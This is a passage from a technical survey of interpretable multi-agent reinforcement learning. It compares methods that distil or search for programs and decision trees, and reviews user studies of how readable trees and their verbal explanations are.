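where both sums run over the steps of the recorded episodes, a stands for the transformer's actions and a′ for the actions the same network takes when the program selects the messages. The constant λ determines how much communication counts. A program can therefore skip a teammate with a high attention weight as long as its message hardly affects the action.

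The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. It makes a small random change to the program, keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes keeps it even if the score gets worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre program. After 10,000 steps, the best program goes into the team.

This search uses only data from the teacher's own episodes, which is the approach that fails for ordinary imitation. Inala and colleagues accept this to save time, because they would otherwise have to simulate new episodes for every candidate. Retraining probably repairs much of the damage, because the program already controls communication at that stage and the network can learn to handle the situations that arise when every robot receives fewer messages.

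They also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher for the choice of messages. Each robot in a team of 20 can choose among 2¹⁹ (524,288) sets of teammates. One resulting policy did fairly well on the task but needed a lot of communication, and another used little communication but performed badly.

### Three tasks and their results

Two of the tasks involve groups of robots that have to reach assigned positions without colliding. In the first, up to four groups cross the same area from different sides. In the second, three groups move between neighbouring squares of a 3 × 3 grid. The task loss measures how far the robots are from their goals and adds a penalty for collisions. The results for these two tasks were:

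| Method | Task loss | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | Lowest | Every robot sends to every other |
| Messages from the nearest robots only | Higher than for the methods that learn whom to listen to | More for the busiest robot than with the program |
| Messages with the highest attention weights only | Lower than with the nearest robots | A few robots have to send many messages |
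| Program without retraining | Poor | Same rules as the retrained program |
| Program with retraining | Close to the full transformer | Least for the busiest robot |

The paper plots the losses but does not list their numerical values, so readers cannot calculate a joint performance ratio. The comparison does test whole teams, because every robot uses the program.

In the four-group task, distance alone is a poor basis for choosing which robots to receive messages from. Sometimes only one group is present and can go straight to its goal. Robots that receive messages only from their nearest neighbours cannot tell whether other groups are there, so they always take a detour. Robots using the program take the detour only when they need to.

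In the third task, the robots have to spread out over a set of goals without being told who should go where. They communicate twice per step, using a separate program for each round. The programs' loss was slightly higher than the full transformer's and about the same as when robots communicated with their nearest neighbours, but the busiest robot sent and received less with the programs. A team without communication had a much higher loss, 4.13.

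Removing random choice from the language left the loss about the same in the first two tasks but increased the number of messages the busiest robot sent. In the third task, it reduced communication but made the loss worse.

Inala and colleagues also trained decision trees to select the messages, and these led to heavy communication in all three tasks. This supports the case for list operations, but the comparison is not quite fair because the trees learned from choices that an optimiser made jointly for the whole team. A single robot may be unable to reproduce those choices from what it sees.

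When every link had a 50% chance of failing, the best program for the grid task had four rules instead of two. Each rule requests one message, so at that failure rate four rules receive two messages on average, as many as two rules receive over reliable links.

### Which part of the team people can read

The program shows only who communicates with whom. The network generates the messages and controls every movement, so an engineer can see why robot 5 requested a message from robot 12 but not what the message means or why robot 5 then turned left. A solver also can't prove from the program alone that the robots won't collide.

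The program guarantees that a robot's action cannot depend directly on messages from teammates it did not select. This guarantee is much weaker with two rounds of communication, because teammates pass on what they have received. If each round's program has two rules, a robot receives two messages in each round, and each of its second-round senders has already received two messages itself. Up to eight other robots can then influence the action. The paper's illustration of the third task shows ten robots, so eight would be all but one of the others.

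The retrained network has also learned to work with fewer messages, and it may move the robots differently from the transformer that the program imitated. The method is therefore better suited to replacing the original team than to explaining its behavior.

### Ranking rules that people have written

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) makes every action traceable to readable rules, but people have to write the rules first. The algorithm then learns which rules should take priority.

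Their main test is RoboCup Takeaway, a simulated football game in which three takers try to win the ball from four keepers. The keepers follow a fixed program, and the takers learn by reinforcement learning. The other teachers in this field are neural networks, but the takers use tile coding, which divides the observations into overlapping grids and learns a number for every cell.

The rules, which Kazhdan and colleagues call arguments, come from earlier research on the game:

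| Argument | Condition | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| TackleBall | The taker is closest to the ball holder | Tackle the ball holder |
| OpenKeeper | A keeper is in an open position | Mark that keeper |
| FarKeeper | A keeper is far from all takers | Mark that keeper |
| MinAngle | Seen from the ball holder, the angle between the taker and a keeper is the smallest | Mark that keeper |
| MinDist | The taker is closest to a keeper | Mark that keeper |

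Each of the last four has a separate version for each keeper, so every taker has 17 arguments. Each student also considers its teammates' arguments, which makes 51 in total. Two arguments conflict if they give the same job to two takers or different jobs to one taker, and the one with the higher value defeats the other.

Suppose that these three arguments apply, with invented values and leaving all others aside:

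- Taker 2 should mark keeper 3 (value 9).
- Taker 1 should mark keeper 3 (value 7).
- Taker 1 should mark keeper 2 (value 5).

The first argument defeats the second because both takers would be marking the same keeper. The second would have defeated the third, but it has itself been defeated, so the third stands and taker 1 marks keeper 2. A reader can trace this decision to taker 2 being better placed to mark keeper 3.

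To find the values, the algorithm lists the arguments that apply at each recorded step. Every argument that recommends the action the teacher took gains a point over every argument that doesn't. The algorithm then discards preferences with too few points and sorts the arguments by the remaining preferences. Where the data don't determine the order, it uses the user's default order.

### How closely the rules match the takers

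For all three takers, tackling the ball came first. The next four arguments suggest different roles:

| Taker | Fidelity | Main role after tackling the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | Marks keeper 2 or 3, whichever is closer by angle or distance |
| 2 | 68% | Marks keeper 3 |
| 3 | 84% | Marks keeper 4 |

Taker 2 has one of the simplest descriptions, but its student chooses a different action almost a third of the time, so the table is weak evidence of what taker 2 does. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that adding more arguments might make the student match taker 2 more closely.

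When students replaced the takers, the average episode lasted 10.71 seconds instead of 9.55. Shorter is better for the takers, so the joint performance ratio is 9.55/10.71, or 0.89. If the students' mistakes were independent, all three would match their teachers only 49% of the time.

The loss may be so small because many mismatches do no harm and because the arguments are sensible football tactics in almost any order. Testing students that used the user's default order without any training data would show how much of the team's performance comes from imitation, but Kazhdan and colleagues do not report such a test.

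Writing the arguments requires knowledge of the task, and a student cannot reproduce a tactic that no argument describes. In a simpler task, driving a car out of a valley, Kazhdan and colleagues generated the arguments automatically. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 intervals each and created one argument for every combination of position interval, velocity interval and one of three actions. This gave 1,200 arguments and a fidelity of 93%. With ten observed numbers instead of two, the same scheme would need about 31 trillion arguments.

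### Programs found by playing

Other researchers search directly for programs that play well, without imitating anything. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Choosing Well Your Opponents* for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight on a grid. Their search randomly changes a program, plays the new version against a set of opponents and keeps the change if the results improve.

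The choice of opponents matters because strategies can beat one another in a cycle. In a small game from the same paper, rangers defend the gates of a park and poachers attack them. If each side prepares only for the other's latest strategy, the search can repeat forever. When the rangers defend gate 2, the poachers attack gate 1. The rangers then move to gate 1, so the poachers attack gate 2, and the rangers go back to gate 2. Playing against all earlier opponents breaks the cycle but is slow, so the algorithm, Local Learner, keeps only the opponents that still help the search.

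In a simulated tournament on seven maps, its programs had an average winning rate of 72%, counting a draw as half a win. They beat the human-written winners of the two latest competitions, with winning rates of 76% and 66%.

Much of this search is wasted because many small changes don't affect a program's behaviour, such as adding a command under a condition that is never true, as Moraes and Lelis (2024) point out in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*. They collect pieces of program that behave differently from one another and build new candidates from these. This produced much stronger programs with the same number of games.

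A MicroRTS program commands all of a player's units, so it avoids the coordination problems of separate trees.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can make larger changes to a program than random search can because they have learned from existing code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a growing body of work that uses language models to write policies as programs, mostly for robots and grid worlds.

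Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, gave a language model the rules of a two-player game and the code of its current opponents, and asked it to write a program that beats those opponents. They tested this on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. After the language model had added 20 programs, the best version of the method earned an average return of 160 per match against 43 hand-written opponents. Neural networks trained in a similar loop averaged −109. A language model that predicted the opponent's next move scored higher, at 193, but produced no program to read.

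In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes and revises one Python program that all agents run. Agents that share a program can still behave differently. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the program receives each agent's number and can use it to assign different roles or territories, so that some agents clean while others gather. In both papers, the program can read the full state of the environment, so a robot that sees only its own surroundings could not run such a program without extra communication.

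The largest teams appear in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* by Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software, to improve the code that assigns tasks and routes to a fleet of robots. The agent started from planners that people had written, tested each change in simulation and looked for bottlenecks in the results.

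In the hardest test, 800 robots shared a grid with 819 free cells. The new program completed 4,253 tasks on average, 35% more than the better of two leading entries from a 2024 competition. With 100 to 700 robots on the same grid, its advantage was 7% to 11%. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700.

Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at KNAPP, tested another program in simulations of real warehouses run by the company. It completed 58.9% more orders than KNAPP's own system. They also prove that the program's algorithm avoids collisions under certain assumptions.

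These programs are readable in a different sense from Inala's two rules. Engineers can inspect, test and change the code, but reading the planner for the crowded grid does not make it easy to predict what a particular robot will do next, because the planner simulates many possible moves before it chooses one.

### When a teacher is still useful

The main advantage of imitation is that a company already running a neural team can use the imitating program to learn how that team behaves, to the extent that the program's fidelity is high. A program written from scratch cannot be used this way, however well it performs.

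A teacher can also make the search for a program easier. On the harder racing track, Verma, Murali and colleagues found no working program without a teacher. But this advantage matters less if a language model can write a good first version, or if people already have a planner that works.

However, someone has to train the teacher, and its faults can carry over. The programs and trees that copied the unreliable racing network crashed as often as the network did. A teacher may also rely on behaviour that the chosen language cannot express well. Even the best imitation then performs worse than a program developed directly for the task.

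Language models could also be used for imitation. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), a coding agent that cannot run the environment works from recorded data. It compares the actions its program would choose with the recorded ones, and it can fit decision trees to the data. Recordings of a neural team could serve as such data, although they would again contain only the situations the teachers encountered.

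## How large a tree people can read

Milani and colleagues limited their trees to depth 6, and Chen and colleagues mostly used depth 4. Both groups wanted trees that people could read, but neither tested whether people could read them. These limits are hard to judge without knowing what the reader wants to do.

Suppose a traffic engineer has the trees for seven signals. To find out why one signal has just turned green, she only has to follow one path from the root to a leaf. Predicting what that signal would do in a situation she has not seen is harder. Remembering the whole policy well enough to notice odd behaviour without looking at the diagram is harder still, and predicting how all seven signals will act together is the hardest.

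Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues observe in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014) that most algorithms for learning readable classifiers are guided by size because comprehensibility is ill-defined. A companion paper from the same group, *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014), measures comprehensibility by how quickly and correctly people perform four tasks: classifying an example, explaining a classification, validating the tree, and discovering something new from it. The first two tasks usually require only a single path, but validating a tree or learning from it can involve most of its branches.

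### Counting tests and combinations

The effort grows at very different rates for these tasks. The table assumes full trees:

| What the reader goes through | One tree, depth 4 | One tree, depth 6 | Three trees, depth 4 | Seven trees, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path per agent | 4 tests | 6 tests | 12 tests | 28 tests |
| Every test | 15 | 63 | 45 | 105 |
| Every leaf, or combination of leaves | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 268,435,456 |

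A single path is manageable to follow even in a very large tree. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees have about 1,800 tests each, but no path has more than 15. Each extra level roughly doubles the work of reading every test. The number of combinations across agents grows fastest, because each new agent multiplies it by 16.

Each combination is one way the agents' rules can apply at the same moment. An engineer who wants to be sure that two signals never send traffic into the same full road has to consider these combinations, not just read each tree separately. Trees smaller than the limit still produce many combinations. One of the published trees for Ingolstadt has only 11 leaves, but seven trees of that size would allow about 19 million.

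Many combinations of leaves can never occur, because the agents' observations are related. In the task where two robots cover two targets, both trees test the same number x. If one tree cuts at 4 and the other at 6, only three of the four combinations can occur, since x can't be at most 4 and above 6 at once. Seven depth-4 trees that all tested a single shared number would have at most 7 × 15 + 1 = 106 possible combinations. The combinations for traffic signals are much less restricted, because each signal's tree mainly tests its own queues.

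A combination that never appears in the recordings may still be possible. The full training budget for the traffic experiments was 1,000 episodes of 125 steps, or 125,000 steps in total. Even if every step produced a new combination, the recordings would contain fewer than one in 2,000 of all combinations.

Adding agents can make the policies too hard to read together, even if every tree is small. If the engineer knows what each signal observes, she can predict all seven signals at one moment with only 28 tests. Predicting a whole episode is much harder, because she must also work out how the traffic will respond before she can read the trees again, which takes up to 3,500 tests and 125 traffic predictions. If she reads each tree correctly 90% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she gets all seven signals right only 48% of the time.

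### Experiments on following and predicting decisions

The available experiments with people concern single trees or single agents, and many use ordinary classification tasks instead of policies.

Silva and colleagues compared a decision tree, a decision list (an ordered list of if-then rules) and a neural network in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Participants used each one as a decision aid for five prompts and rated its usability and interpretability. The degrees of freedom in the statistics imply that 15 people each tried all three aids. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

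These effects were large. The published test statistics imply that the type of aid explains about 58% of the variation in ratings after removing differences between participants. For completion times, they imply a Kendall's W of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the three aids ranked in the same order for every participant. But the study compared different kinds of model, so we can't infer from it how large a tree can grow before it loses its advantage over a network.

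*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) asked 231 online participants to predict an agent's actions, giving each a tree, a program or one of two text descriptions. People with the tree answered 1.14 more questions correctly on average than people with the basic text, and 1.26 more than people with a modified version of it. Yet participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree. They also found the program harder to use than the tree or either text, which suggests that short programs are not necessarily easy to read.

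Asking people about an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), participants used either a tree or a linear model to predict the output of an image-recognition network. They were right 74.7% of the time with the tree and 62.8% with the linear model, and took about the same time with both. The difference is medium-sized, about half a standard deviation, but the two 95% confidence intervals overlap (66% to 83% and 54% to 71%).

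Layout also matters. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) found that people answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, than with trees or rules. Engineers could print a small policy as a table without changing what it does.

### Experiments on size and memory

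*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) provides the most direct evidence on size. In the study, 69 people answered 98 questions about classification trees that differed in number of leaves, depth, number of branches at each node and how they were drawn. The most important factor was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer the question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if the question concerns a leaf near the root, and a tree's maximum depth is a poor guide to how hard a typical question will be.

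*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine on the length of an explanation that people can understand. This allows trees of up to depth 9 if the limit applies to one path, but only depth 3 if it applies to a whole policy that someone wants to remember, since a full tree has 7 tests at depth 3 and 15 at depth 4. By this standard, HYDRAVIPER's depth-4 trees are easy to follow one path at a time but too large to remember whole.

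People seem to find trees hard to remember. Participants in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) sorted database records into categories, using patterns from either a decision tree or the paper's own clustering method. They did well with the tree's patterns in front of them, but much worse when they had to answer from memory. The researchers suspect that participants soon realised that spending longer trying to recall the patterns wouldn't help. An engineer who watches live traffic without the diagram also has to rely on memory.

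Some kinds of complexity cause few or no extra mistakes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 600 people for six experiments with explanations that were not trees. Repeating variables, adding terms to the output and introducing new concepts had at most small effects on accuracy. But the analysis included only people who had shown they could do the task reasonably well, so less capable readers might have struggled more.

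*EUCA* (2021) tested ways of explaining AI to end users, and several lay participants had reservations about a tree with only two features and two layers. One said it was "more like a program in process" and didn't need to be on the first screen. Another, who was looking at house prices, only wanted to see where their own house was on the tree. Highlighting the path that applies to their house would meet that request, and it works equally well for a tree of depth 4 or 15.

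Developers could predict how well people will understand a particular tree instead of setting a fixed size limit. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* trained people to use trees to identify suspected cases of cancer and found that comprehension correlated with characteristics of the trees. It then trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to choose between trees. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification. A similar model for agent teams would need data on how well people answer questions about several trees at once.

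### Short trees with obscure features

Size is also a misleading measure when the tests themselves are hard to understand. Suppose that a neural network turns a delivery robot's camera images into a number called `go_score`. The robot's tree might then have a single test:

```
go_score ≤ 0.5?
├── no:   advance
└── yes:  wait
```

A tree of depth 1 that splits on a score calculated by a network might match its teacher perfectly. But the network has already made the decision when it calculates the score, and the tree doesn't explain how the network made it.

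*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distills networks that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man into trees that test 16 numbers, which a network computes from the screen image. None of these numbers has a known meaning. In one state, the tree selects action 7 because F13 > 0.81, F7 ≤ 1.97 and F11 ≤ 20.08. A reader can check these inequalities but can't tell from them whether the agent is chasing food or running from a ghost.

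The researchers asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four states, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. This tests whether people can follow thresholds, which they can do without understanding the game. The questions may also belong to a different version of the tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12 that are mostly in the thousands, while the thresholds on the path above range from 0.81 to 20.08.

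In the same paper, a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft is much clearer because it tests physical quantities. On one path, the craft fires its main engine if its vertical velocity is at most −0.05, its rotation speed is at most 0.02, and its vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The third test makes the first redundant, so a reader can shorten the path to "falling at 0.1 or faster and rotating at no more than 0.02". Long paths often test the same feature several times, and software can merge these tests.

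Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to depth 3 to make them readable, but they report returns and fidelities for the full trees. The full spacecraft tree kept 82% of one teacher's return. Readers of the printed trees therefore see simpler policies whose performance is unknown.

Engineered features can also make trees more readable, but they help less when they need more explanation. Most people would immediately understand the difference between the two robots' distances to the doorway. The drones' "distance to the nearest target" sounds just as simple, but readers need to know that it includes targets the drone can't detect.

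Combining features inside the tests, as RGMDT does, also makes trees smaller, but the tests become harder to read. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) note this trade-off. Instead of building a tree, their method divides the possible states into regions around chosen points and gives each region one linear formula. To follow a decision, a reader has to find the nearest point and then calculate a weighted sum.

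### Pruning a distilled tree

One way to get a smaller tree is to distil a large one and then remove the parts it can do without. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and applies a method called DACP:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.
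4. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
5. If the reward is too low, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
6. Repeat until nothing more can go.

Two settings limit how far the reward may fall during pruning. In an invented example, the original tree earns 200, each step may lose at most 5% of that, and the final tree must keep at least 80%. The first pruned tree must then earn at least 190. If it earns exactly 190, the next must earn at least 180, and so on down to 160. Small losses can add up over several steps, but the total can't exceed 40.

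These are some of the steps for a simulated spacecraft with finely adjustable engines:

| Leaves | Mean reward and spread | Share of the teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves earns 87% of the original tree's reward with 3% of its leaves. It also earns more than the 116-leaf tree from which it was pruned. Pruning may have removed some harmful branches, but the rewards vary so much that luck may also play a part. Developers who choose the best tree from a long series of such measurements should test it again on new episodes.

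Thirty-two leaves would fit into a balanced tree of depth 5, but pruning doesn't keep trees balanced, so some paths may be longer. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, DACP's last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. The study used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and didn't test any readers. It acknowledges that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

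All the pruned trees control single agents. In a team, rarely visited branches may be the ones that deal with a teammate's mistake. Suppose a robot's tree has a branch for reversing out of the doorway. The robot needs this branch in one episode out of 100, where it prevents a loss of 20 points, so removing it lowers the average return by only 0.2 points. If the team normally earns 10 points and the pruning method allows a drop of 5%, or 0.5 points, the method will remove the branch. There is also a 61% chance that the situation never comes up in a test of 50 episodes.

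Multiplying the visit counts by VIPER's weights could protect such branches. For a team, the test in step 4 should also run all the pruned trees together, because an agent may often need a branch it rarely used with a good teammate once that teammate's tree is pruned.

### Searching for the smallest adequate tree

Pruning can only simplify a tree that already exists. DTPAYNT, the tool from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, looks for the best policy that a tree of a given depth can represent. It needs an exact model of the task, with all the states and transition probabilities, and works as follows:

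1. Start with the set of all trees up to the chosen depth.
2. Calculate the best policy for a relaxed version of the problem, which allows everything these trees can do and more.
3. If even this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, ask a solver whether any tree in the set represents the policy exactly. If one does, it becomes the best tree so far.
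5. If none does, split the set in two and repeat the process with each part.

Step 3 makes the search practical because it can rule out a huge number of trees without examining each one.

In a small maze where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. If an average of 13.3 steps is acceptable, a tree of depth 2 is enough. The smaller tree routes the robot around a staircase-shaped corner that takes many rules to navigate well, and gives poor moves on the rare occasions when the robot slips into it.

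Larger problems show how much of a policy's complexity can be unnecessary. The comparison is with dtControl, a tool that turns a fixed optimal policy into a tree:

| Model | Tests in dtControl's tree | Tests in the smaller tree | Performance of the smaller tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consensus protocol | About 380 | 10 | 93% of the way from random to optimal |
| A network protocol with 1.5 million states | 236 | 22 | Less than 1% below optimal |
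| A model with 1 million states | About 393,000 | 0 | Optimal |

In the last case, the tree always recommends the same action and chooses at random where that action isn't available. The fixed policy needed hundreds of thousands of tests only because it made arbitrary choices in states where the choice made no difference. This can happen in distillation too, because a student that copies all of its teacher's actions needs leaves for the arbitrary ones. VIPER reduces the problem by giving such states little weight.

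For the network protocol, DTPAYNT replaced branches of dtControl's tree with smaller ones, one at a time, because it could not have searched for a tree of that size all at once. The tool also does less well when a good policy needs a depth of more than 8. In a larger maze, it found a tree 25 times smaller than dtControl's, but that tree closed only 76% of the gap between random and optimal performance. Because DTPAYNT minimises depth, its trees can also have more tests overall. In one model, it reduced the depth from 7 to 4 but increased the number of tests from 12 to 14, which helps a reader who follows a single path but not one who reads the whole tree.

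The experiments treat every task as having one decision-maker that sees the whole state. With a team, each tree could use only its own agent's observations, and the number of states would grow quickly. Two of Farooq and Iqbal's drones have 160,000 combinations of positions, which is well within the range the tool has handled. With three drones, there are 64 million, about 40 times the number of states in the largest model in the table.

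### Putting a path into words

A language model can also describe the relevant path, so the reader doesn't have to look at the tree at all. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 29 participants in their rescue task with a medic and an engineer. Participants watched one of the agents and predicted its next move, first without help and then with an explanation from one of four sources:

- A language model that received the path through the tree.
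- A language model that received recorded states and actions instead.
- A fixed template that listed the tests on the path.
- A human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with the language model's description of the path as without any explanation. For example, if people had been right 40% of the time without an explanation, this would raise their accuracy to about 73%. The odds were 14 times as high as with the explanations based on recordings and 18 times as high as with the template. They did not differ significantly from the odds with the human expert's explanation.

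Judging by the ratios, people with the template appear to have done worse than people with no explanation, even though the template stated the path correctly. An accurate but badly presented list of tests can apparently distract readers from what they would otherwise notice. The language model's interpretation was much more useful, but such interpretations can depart from the tree, for instance by naming a victim or a pile of rubble that isn't there, or by giving the agent a goal that none of the tests supports.

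Basing the explanations on a path made such false statements much rarer, but participants could not reliably detect the ones that remained. There was no significant relationship between the explanations that contained false information and those that participants marked as false. Some participants said in interviews that they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's current strategy because those explanations might have been valid for another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to prevent false statements instead of relying on users to find them.

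The explanations in Qian and colleagues' work have the opposite weakness. Their language model's explanation of a Ms. Pac-Man move just repeats that one feature was above its threshold and two others were below theirs. This is faithful to the tree but gives readers no new information, because a language model can't supply a meaning that the features lack.

Developers could catch some errors with a program that compares every number and object in the explanation with the tests on the path. Claims about intentions are harder to check. For example, "The engineer is exploring" doesn't correspond to any single test, and whether it is a fair summary depends on the rest of the tree.

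A path also covers only the current decision. When the agent was about to reach its goal, its path contained little information about what it would do afterwards. For agents that put rescue first, the language model GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 40% of these cases with the path, compared with 65% with no information about the agent's behaviour.

Of the remedies in these studies, only verbal explanations have been tested with more than one agent in the environment, and each explanation covered a single agent. For example, if the medic is waiting for the engineer to clear a room, the medic's path through its tree may include a test for rubble, but the reader also needs the engineer's tree to know when the engineer will come.
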